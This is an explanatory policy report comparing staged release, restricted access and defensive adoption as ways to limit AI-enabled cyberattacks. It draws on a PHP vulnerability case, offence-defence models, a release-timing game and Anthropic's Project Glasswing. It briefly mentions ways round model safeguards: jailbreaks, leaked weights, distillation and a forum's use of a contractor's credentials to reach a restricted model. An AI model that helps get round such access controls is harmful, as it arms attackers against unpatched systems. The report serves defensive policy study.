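# Staged release, restricted access and support for defenders: three ways to limit the misuse of AI compared

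## The three levers and the contest between attackers and defenders

Staged release, restricted access and defensive adoption are three ways to limit AI misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. They matter most for dual-use capabilities, which are useful for both attack and defence. A developer could in principle train such a capability out of a model, but defenders would then lose it too. The three levers instead affect who has the capability, when they get it and what they do with it.

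Finding flaws in software is the standard example. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can abuse, an exploit is a working method of abusing it, and a patch is an update that removes it. If a model reads a program and lists its vulnerabilities, the maintainer can use the list to write patches, and a criminal can use the same list to write exploits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, uses vulnerability detection as its example of a defensive tool that may also help attackers.

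Developers could let models find flaws but not write exploits. Opinions differ on how much this would hurt defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need exploits too, because a list of possible flaws does not show which ones an attacker would use, while a trial attack on their own systems does. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes one main defensive use for exploit-writing, which is proving to a maintainer that a reported flaw is real and serious. Otherwise, it predicts that exploit-writing will strongly favour attackers. On either view, blocking exploit-writing for everyone would remove something defenders can use.

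Staged release changes when a group gets a capability. The developer gives the model to successive groups of users, with wider release planned, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a new model in 2026 to secure their software. This gives defenders a head start, a period in which they have a capability that attackers lack. With restricted access, some groups may never get the capability, because the developer limits it to approved users or uses without promising a general release. The developer may offer vetted access, with fewer safeguards for customers who pass checks on identity and purpose, or run a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Defensive adoption is the process of defenders putting AI to use, from first access to protection in place. The third lever is anything that speeds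 up this process, such as money, staff or better tools.

Staged release might give a regional hospital a flaw-finding model in June and the general public the same model in December. Under restricted access, the hospital gets the model if it passes the vetting, and a ransomware gang never gets it. Neither approach helps the hospital much if it has nobody to run the model and install the fixes, a problem that support for adoption is meant to address.

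Staged release and restricted access also share a weakness. Attackers may get a comparable capability from a substitute: a rival company's model, stolen weights (the trained parameters that make up a model), or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Support for defenders is less exposed to this problem, because a repaired server stays repaired whichever model the attacker has.

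### One flaw, from discovery to installation

PHP, a free programming language, runs about 70% of the world's websites. In 2024 its maintainers learned of a weakness in how it handles running out of memory. When this happens, PHP drops its current task and starts a clean-up routine. If the task was to build a piece of data, the routine processes the unfinished piece as though it were complete. An attacker who uses a specially made web request to put the right bytes in that part of memory can run code on the server, as Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains. The maintainers did not at first consider the weakness urgent, and they debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. The PHP Foundation, which looks after the language, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. It later called the delay a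 structural failure, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026).

On 30 July 2026 researchers from Calif, a Californian security firm, began auditing PHP with OpenAI's models at the Foundation's request. On 11 August one of them found an exploitable form of the flaw. OpenAI's own researchers found it the same day, and the security firm Wiz later found a second, related vulnerability, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). People had looked at the flaw for two years without producing an exploit or a fix. Wiz's researchers, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said the necessary chain of steps was at the edge of what people could manage unaided. Tom's Hardware suggests that without AI the flaws might never have become exploitable, and so might have stayed harmless, though this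 is reassuring only if attackers never get a comparable model.

The finders then followed coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a vulnerability privately so that the maintainer can fix it before it becomes public. Finders usually set a limit of 90 days, after which they publish whether or not a patch exists, so that a maintainer cannot ignore a report indefinitely. Downstream software suppliers often get the patch early under an embargo so that they can have their own updates ready at the agreed release time. None of this is legally binding. *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, a commentary on the PHP case by the security company Akamai, says the system works because the participants want it to.

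The embargo nearly held for PHP. The repair needed major changes to the language's core, and the Foundation planned to release it on 22 October. On 20 October the flaws' reference numbers spread online, and Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day. Chainguard, a supplier that had the patch under embargo, then released software containing it more than six hours before the new time, according to the Foundation's account in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). Those hours mattered because attackers compare the repaired program with the old one to work out what changed. *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship*, by the network company Fastly, explains that they routinely do so within hours of a release. A patch's release therefore puts anyone who has not installed it in more danger.

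Installation was the slowest step. About 73% of PHP installations ran versions the project no longer supported. On 19 November, Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported, citing the scanning firm Censys, that more than half of over 50 million exposed servers still lacked the patch. Akamai cites estimates of two to five million exposed hosts, so the absolute number is unreliable. The harm so far looks small relative to the number of exposed servers. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) describes millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because attacking a live server is harder than demonstrating the attack. Cybernews also reports a breach of a network affiliated with the US government and dozens of compromised firewalls.

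It is less clear that only defenders knew of the flaw before it was fixed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026), the Foundation's director knew of no reported exploitation before the fix, but the timeline in Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) shows that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt on 17 October. An attempt on a decoy doesn't show that any real system was breached, but it does suggest that someone outside the group of defenders knew enough to try four days before the fix.

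The audit took 12 days to find an exploitable flaw, the patch took another 71, and 29 days after that half the machines were still vulnerable. AI had sped up the search far more than the repair. The PHP case only partly supports Tom's Hardware's conclusion that AI scanning has made the 90-day window pointless, since the patch arrived within the window and the secrecy mostly held. But two teams found the flaw on the same day, though both belonged to one programme, and a long embargo relies on no hostile team finding it too.

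### Why better tools can help attackers first

The offence-defence balance is how easily attackers can cause harm relative to how easily defenders can prevent it. Strategists first applied the idea to armies and borders, often treating the balance as a fixed ratio. If an invader must spend $3 million to overcome a defender's $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) pointed out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, half a border wall gives much less than half the protection of a whole one, because invaders can go round the end.

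Their model of software flaws is simple enough to work by hand. A system contains *N* vulnerabilities. The attacker puts in *A* units of effort and the defender *D*, and each unit finds one vulnerability on average. The two sides search independently, and no new flaws appear meanwhile. The attacker wants zero-days, vulnerabilities that it has found and the defender has not. The expected number is

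E[S] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

where the first term is what the attacker finds and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides make equal efforts. With one unit each the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days, and with five units each, 2.5. At eight the figure falls to 1.6, and at ten it is zero. When both sides search a little, they mostly find different things, which suits the attacker. When both search a great deal, the defender has found nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They treat a better search tool as equivalent to more effort, so an AI model that goes to everyone at once moves both sides along the curve together, first up and then down.

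*Vulnerabilities and exploits* reaches a similar conclusion from evidence from 2026, describing a shift from sparse to dense searching. Its author guesses that Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Glasswing, and earlier tools have together found 70 to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code Mythos reviewed. If that guess is right, those programs are already past the top of the curve. Bruce Schneier, a veteran writer on security, is less certain. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security, he lists how abundant flaws are and how well AI can find the subtle ones among the unknowns.

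Defenders may not get this favourable outcome, for several reasons. Saturation has to be possible, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it is for missile defence, because interceptors interfere with one another long before there are enough to cover the sky. More missiles on both sides would probably mean more hits. Saturation also has to be affordable. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, warns that the strongest AI capabilities are becoming expensive to run, so defenders may not be able to cover all their systems while attackers can still afford to search a small part of them. Finally, defenders have to make the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) observes that the result depends on companies investing in defence, which is a fair assumption for leading technology firms but not for many others.

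If both sides run the same model on the same code, however, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours the defender. Attackers can respond by looking where defenders do not. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* notes that they already concentrate on code that nobody has tested by fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program masses of odd inputs to see what breaks.

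*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a newer model in which an early defensive advantage can wear away, the reverse of the order in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. It tracks a ratio *R*, the effect of one more unit of the attacker's AI divided by the effect of one more unit of the defender's. *R* rises as the defender invests, because part of the attacker's gain comes from eroding the defender's own AI. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the same ratio at equal effort is (*N* − *D*)/*D*, which falls as effort grows. With ten flaws, it is 4 when each side has put in two units, 1 at five units and 0.25 at eight. The models differ because a defensive AI system can itself be attacked, while a repaired flaw gives the attacker nothing further to work on. The older model seems to fit vulnerability discovery better.

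The formula's weakest point is that it counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. The PHP maintainers found theirs in 2024, but users stay exposed until they install the patch. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* expects a rough 2026 and 2027 because patches will reveal old flaws faster than users install the fixes, though it expects discovery to favour defence in the long run.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions attempts to judge whether attackers or defenders are ahead. People use "offense-defense balance" to mean relative spending, the extent of damage, the power to coerce or difficulty, and these measures may not agree. The paper concludes that the aim is to shift the balance further towards defence, whichever side is ahead. The practical question is then which interventions can do that.

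### Where the levers act

Developers were limiting access to AI models before the current worry about hacking. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. In 2022 Toby Shevlane set out structured access, in which users reach a model through an interface the developer controls instead of receiving a copy, so the developer keeps control of the safeguards. In 2023 Irene Solaiman described a range of release options between fully closed and fully open, including staged release.

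Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, place both ideas within a longer causal chain. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, and one of them uses it harmfully, which causes an initial harm and then a wider impact. In their example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write convincing fraudulent emails, gets into an arms manufacturer's files, and sells them to a foreign state. Capability-modifying measures act on the development or spread of the capability. Adaptive measures take both as given and act later in the chain. For example, a company can make its staff's contact details harder to obtain, train people to recognise the emails, or keep false documents among the real ones so that the stolen files are worth less. Staged release and restricted access are capability-modifying, while defensive adoption is adaptive.

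Bernardi and colleagues expect capability-modifying measures to weaken with time. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Users can get past safeguards with specially written prompts, called jailbreaks, and weights can leak, as Llama's did a week after Meta first let researchers request them. They still recommend staged release, because it gives society more time to adapt. Some writers call the time before a capability spreads widely the adaptation buffer, and on this account the benefit of a delay depends largely on how defenders use it.

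*Asymmetry by Design*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets out a continuum of "differential access" based on how freely a developer should share AI cyber capabilities. For lower-risk capabilities, developers promote access by making them openly available and actively encouraging their use. For medium-risk ones, they manage access by controlling distribution and putting certain defenders first. For the riskiest, they deny access by default and admit only a select few. Defenders keep some access even at the strict end, so the scheme is not a plain ban. Promoting access also overlaps with support for adoption, since it includes encouraging defenders to use the capabilities available to them. Timing plays little part in the continuum, but a developer could use it to stage a release, denying access to a capability by default at first and moving towards open access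 as defenders fix the flaws it finds.

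## Staged release: how early access gives defenders a head start

### GPT-2 and the 264-day delay

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but publicly released only a much smaller version with 124 million. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

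OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2, each to everyone at once, whereas Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave one model to a growing list of organisations. But some outsiders did get GPT-2's larger versions early, and by August four research groups were studying the full model. Cornell University looked at whether readers believed its text, the Middlebury Institute at how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon at its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin at how well software could detect its output. Unlike software maintainers, these groups could not repair anything, but they could find out how worried to be and whether detection would work.

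OpenAI wanted the delay to give people time to assess each version, discuss it and see the effects of its release before the next one came out. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. Biologists and security researchers had long argued about when to publish dangerous findings, and OpenAI hoped to start a similar discussion in AI.

The delay produced some information. In one Cornell test, 72% of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from The New York Times. Cornell later scored credibility out of 10, and the full model got 6.91, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. This made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But nine months had not produced a dependable defence. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and the company thought a working system would probably need at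 least 99.9%.

At the final release, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse but conceded that it could not know of every threat. This doesn't show that the delay worked, because there may have been little misuse to prevent. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models, so the last stage can have protected very little. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway to give others a complete staged release to learn from.

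Early access also gives the developer some power over the people who study its model, since an auditor who publishes unflattering results may fear losing access next time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early recipients instead of the developer.

### From delaying a disclosure to delaying a model

Economists had already modeled how long to keep a software flaw secret. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Arora, Telang and Xu describe a public body that sets a protected period before disclosure and a vendor that decides when to release the patch. Left alone, the vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, so the public body does best to shorten the period to push the vendor to hurry. A longer period does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect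 themselves with a workaround, the public body can shorten the period further, although those users' actions can leave everyone else worse off.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies this timing decision to the release of AI models that find flaws, rather than to the disclosure of single flaws. It argues that coordinated disclosure works when attackers don't already know the flaw, the maintainer can patch it before anyone else rediscovers it, and attackers need a long time to turn a published patch into an exploit. AI weakens all three conditions. If secrecy about a flaw no longer protects defenders for long, their head start has to come from having a better model than the attackers have.

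Their paper models the release as a game between a lab, defenders and attackers. The lab moves first and chooses how many weeks attackers must wait for its new model. If it chooses zero, both sides get the model immediately (public release). If it chooses a larger number, defenders get the model immediately and attackers get it after the wait (early release). The lab can also withhold the model from both sides, who then keep using the previous one (embargo). This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the others respond to it.

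Defenders and attackers then race over at most three flaws. In each weekly round, each side attempts one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, after which it can attack in every remaining round. A side's AI model determines its chance of completing a step, and a side that fails tries again. Once the patch is out, attackers can also take a shortcut by deriving an exploit from it.

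An attack does one unit of damage per round until the patch ships. Users then install the patch at a steady rate, and the damage falls to zero over nine weeks. Landolt and colleagues chose nine weeks to match the software sector's average repair time of about 63 days. They solve the 48-round game backwards from the last round, finding each side's best move given the other's. The lab's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a fixed amount for every week it keeps the model from attackers.

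### A worked example

Part of the race is easy to work out by hand. If a step succeeds with probability *p* in each round, it takes 1/*p* rounds on average. Landolt and colleagues estimate these probabilities for five AI models. With Claude Mythos Preview, a player has a 0.31 chance per week of finding a flaw. The figures are 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing one. Shipping always takes one round. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the average times are:

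Attackers: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

Defenders: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks

For Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, the chances of success are 0.22 for finding a flaw, 0.14 for an exploit, 0.24 for a patch and 0.29 for a test. With these chances, attackers need 11.7 weeks and defenders need 13.2.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attackers' exploit ready | Defenders' patch shipped | Who is ahead |
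|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides (public release) | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attackers, by 3.1 weeks |
| Neither side (embargo) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attackers, by 1.5 weeks |
| Defenders only (early release) | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defenders, by 1.5 weeks |

Public release makes defenders three weeks faster and attackers 4.6 weeks faster, which doubles the attackers' lead. Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits, which only attackers need to do, and no model shortens the defenders' shipping step. Giving defenders early access is the only one of the three policies that puts them ahead.

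A lead of 1.5 weeks reduces the damage but does not prevent it. The calculation leaves out the time users take to install the patch and the shortcut attackers gain by working from the published patch. When the attackers' exploit arrives 1.5 weeks after the patch, only about 17% of machines have installed it. Attackers who start from the patch need 5.9 weeks on average with Opus 4.6, or 3.4 with Mythos Preview, and some machines are still exposed by then. These figures are also averages of random waits, so attackers will often finish before defenders even under early release.

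### What the full game adds

The full game, which includes the shortcut and the slow installation, gives the same ordering. When Landolt and colleagues move both sides together from GPT-4o, the weakest of their five AI models, to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Defender welfare barely changes, going from −13.79 to −13.22. If defenders have Mythos Preview while attackers stay on Opus 4.6, the attack frequency is 0.26 and defender welfare is −9.47.

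In the main two-flaw case, the lab does best to make attackers wait 24 weeks. The attack frequency is then 0.27, and welfare is 3.48 higher than under public release. Each week of delay subtracts 0.05 from the lab's payoff, or 1.2 in total, which leaves a net gain of about 2.3.

Landolt and colleagues also solved the game 150 times for each of four successive model upgrades, varying the estimated probabilities each time. Early release was the best policy in 80 to 95% of these runs. The share was lowest for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, where the new model was only slightly better, and highest for Mythos Preview. A head start is worth more when the new model is a big improvement, especially at offence.

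The two repair steps, writing and testing patches, had the most influence on attackers' success and defenders' welfare. Installation also matters, because attackers would stop using the shortcut if users installed a patch completely within about two weeks instead of nine.

### How far to trust the result

Early release predictably helps defenders more than public release does, because the game is zero-sum and anything that slows attackers without slowing defenders helps defenders. The numbers are weak evidence of how large the benefit is and whether it is worth the delay.

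The penalty for delay is not based on data. Landolt and colleagues tried several values and picked one from the range where a window of intermediate length is best. Some early release remained the best choice for Mythos Preview at every penalty they examined, but the best length depends on the penalty and on the number of flaws. At the same penalty, the best window is 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two. Glasswing's partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks, far more than the game can handle. The 168-day figure should not guide anyone's release date, and Landolt and colleagues themselves say that they have identified a strategy and not a precise duration.

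The probabilities came from one language model, GPT-5.1, which read benchmark results while playing a panel of five experts, among them a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The draws reflect how much the five disagreed, so they capture little of any error the five might share. Even that disagreement is enough to change the outcome of the worked example. If Opus 4.6 is one standard deviation better than the panel's average at finding flaws and writing exploits, attackers need 9.4 weeks instead of 11.7 and finish before the patch. Early release would still be better than public release, under which attackers need 7.1 weeks.

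Direct measurements suggest that the panel underrated the gap between the two models. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes an Anthropic test on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The panel put Mythos Preview's weekly chance at less than double that of Opus 4.6. A bigger gap would make the head start more valuable, at least against attackers who rely on AI. Skilled human attackers can write exploits without it.

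Weekly rounds are also too slow for both sides. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May put the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks, while the panel's probabilities imply almost seven weeks for writing, testing and shipping a patch. If both sides still take 3.2 weeks to find the flaw, attackers would have an exploit almost immediately afterwards, and defenders would ship a patch at about 5.2 weeks. Attackers would still lead under public release, now by about two weeks, so the argument for a head start still holds. But fast exploit-writing limits what a head start can achieve once a patch is public.

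In the game, attackers cannot get a comparable model from anyone else during the window, but in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months. The game also leaves out the possibility of a leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days (Solaiman, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023).

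Members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day, using the credentials of one member who worked for an outside contractor, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing a Bloomberg report. They reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. David Lindner, a security chief quoted by Fortune (2026), thought a leak was nearly inevitable, since thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. This kind of leak is less serious than a theft of the model's weights, because a developer can cancel stolen credentials. Still, each organisation added to an early-access programme brings in more people who might leak the model, so a programme that reaches more defenders may give them a shorter head start.

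The game also has a single defender, who receives the AI model and repairs everything. In reality, most defenders got no access to Mythos Preview and had to wait for others to release patches.

### Project Glasswing, April to October 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after a data leak revealed its existence in March. It gave access to eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Many partners' head start began several weeks before the announcement, when they started using the model.

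Most of the launch partners write software that other organisations run. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, the fix can reach a great many computers whose owners never use the AI model. Early access for these partners is therefore an efficient way to spread the benefits of a scarce capability, as long as those owners install the update.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to cover much of the early use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output (a token is a short piece of text). Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, whose maintainers often work unpaid. In return, partners were to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

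It was unclear at first whether this counted as staged release. Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, which sounds like restricted access. But it hoped eventually to offer models of the same class to everyone, with no set date, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable Opus model, where a failure would matter less.

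On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors mostly missing from the first group. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

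A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. This Mythos-class model had classifiers that detected requests about hacking and some other subjects and passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing's members could move to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the safeguards on hacking. Anthropic now described its safeguards as robust enough for general release. It reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, and had found none. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

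It is hard to tell what changed in that week. In an interview for *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards. Nolan also notes that the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before the release. Both could be relevant, but the public evidence does not show how much either mattered.

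The public release came on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement of Glasswing. A 24-week window would have lasted until 22 September. Users in Landolt and colleagues' game also take nine weeks to install a patch. At that rate, only a patch that shipped on or before 7 April would have reached all its users by the release, and most of Glasswing's patches came later. If Fable 5 had been released without safeguards, attackers would have had many unpatched machines to target.

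But Fable 5 was not a public release in the game's sense, because as long as the classifiers work, an attacker who asks for an exploit gets an answer from Opus 4.8, while Glasswing's members use Mythos 5. The gap between attackers and defenders remains, but it now depends on the classifiers instead of a waiting period. Anthropic had moved from staged release to restricted access for hacking, and had made the model's other capabilities generally available, with limits on biology and chemistry. A US export directive interrupted access to both models later in June. On 6 October Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move into the Specialized Access tier of its Cyber Verification Program, to which security professionals can apply.

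### What a delay costs

A general-purpose model has many uses besides finding flaws, and delaying its release delays them all. One early customer, the payments company Stripe, used Fable 5 to make a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, and estimated that a team would have needed over two months. In early figures from Anthropic, more than 95% of sessions with Fable 5 never triggered the classifiers. If that is typical, the nine-week delay held back mostly harmless work. Landolt and colleagues' game does not include ordinary users, so these users' losses count only if the lab includes them in its penalty for delay.

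Staged release also keeps the best tools from many defenders. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but only about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview at the time. The rest could scan their code only with weaker models. Willison, a software developer without access, wrote in April that he accepted the restriction because the risks were credible and giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

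Classifiers let the developer end the delay sooner, but they have drawbacks too. Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release Fable 5 quickly. At first, most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, went to the weaker model, as did some legitimate security work. With more time, Anthropic might have built more precise classifiers. A developer in this position chooses between making everyone wait and giving some users a worse product straight away.

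A delay costs the developer revenue. Fable 5 was priced at $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output, double the price of Opus 4.8 according to Nolan, and during the delay Anthropic could not sell a model of this class to the public. It was also giving away credits. But a delay can also be good publicity. Willison remarks that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build excitement about it, though he thought the caution was justified in this case. Some delays also have reasons other than safety. In June, Anthropic limited Fable 5 on its subscription plans because it was unsure whether it had enough computing capacity.

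These private costs matter because the developer chooses the release date. In the game, the lab counts all harm to defenders as its own loss, and a charge of 0.05 means that it counts a week's delay as equal to a twentieth of the damage from one unpatched flaw being attacked for a week. A real company bears all of its lost sales but only part of the harm from attacks. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that the lab may therefore choose a shorter window than is best for society. Arora, Telang and Xu found the opposite problem with software vendors, who take too long to release patches and need a deadline, whereas an AI developer under commercial pressure may need a reason to wait.

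Defenders may still need a deadline. In the game, defenders work at full speed however long the window is, whereas the vendors in the 2008 paper work faster when the protected period is shorter. Glasswing's partners had no fixed date, and the public release came a week after Anthropic had said the necessary safeguards did not exist. About 150 organisations joined during that week, so they had access for seven days or less before the public release. Announcing a minimum window in advance would let such organisations plan their repairs, but the developer would then have to keep to it even if a rival released a similar model first.

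## How long a head start lasts before attackers find substitutes

### Routes to a substitute

A minimum window helps defenders only while attackers have no substitute. Besides rival models, open-weight releases and stolen weights, attackers have two other ways to get one. A competitor may use distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. Someone with an account may also resell access to the original model. The head start ends as soon as any one of these routes works. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds that a substitute only has to be good enough for the attacker's task. A model may be able to find flaws long before it can break into a network by itself.

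A single developer can slow theft, distillation and resale by guarding its weights, closing accounts that harvest answers and checking who its customers are. Limiting early access also helps, because nobody can distil a model they cannot query. The developer can close a resold account, but it cannot recall stolen weights or a distilled copy. It also has almost no control over what its rivals build or publish, so even with perfect security it will lose its lead as they catch up.

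Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests that distillation would fit the weak hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3. That is plausible, because a distilled model learns only from the answers its maker can collect, and classifiers keep most exploits out of those answers. The accusation is still unproven, but if it is true and explains the results, blocking one skill can slow its spread by distillation even while the rest of the model is public.

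Theft and resale are hard to date because the people involved keep quiet about them. Releases of rival and open-weight models are public, so nearly all measurements of how long a head start lasts are based on them.

### GPT-5.5 and the size of Anthropic's lead

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, the same month as Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview finished it in three runs out of ten and GPT-5.5 in two, as Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reported in May. That difference is too small to rank the two models. No model before Mythos Preview had finished the simulation.

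In June, the research organisation Epoch AI found a wider gap in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI gives two reasons why the models had looked level. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Glasswing's members received, and scores on many of the benchmarks were too close to the maximum to separate two strong models.

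Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, so progress at the usual pace would have reached the same level around November, though a particular rival could get there earlier or later. The index mostly measures exploit-writing, and Mythos Preview may never have had much of a lead at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners when they received Mythos Preview's results, which consisted of one minor flaw and four false alarms. The startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. An attacker looking for flaws may therefore have had a substitute on the day Glasswing began, but one who wanted a model to write difficult exploits probably did not.

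GPT-5.5 did not by itself end the defenders' head start, because OpenAI limited the model too. The public version had stricter safeguards, and the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber went to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. Attackers gain from a rival company's closed model only if its safeguards fail or the company relaxes them. But Anthropic no longer had sole control over when the head start would end, because OpenAI could now end it too.

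### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are harder to contain because users can remove their refusals and the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw the copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind comparable closed models. For models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

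AISI compares an open model with a closed model that has similar scores and counts the months between their releases. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks such as The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
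| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates how far V4-Pro lags. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and none has active defenders. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underrates them slightly.

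Other measurements are similar. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability on par with Opus 4.6's. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months in a separate study of 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The lag in hacking may differ from the lag in other abilities. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier in overall capability, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.

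AISI's estimate has a more serious limit for anyone planning a head start. All the closed models it matched with open ones came out before Mythos Preview. The comparison shows how quickly open developers followed ordinary progress, but AISI warns that it does not predict whether they will reproduce the April jump.

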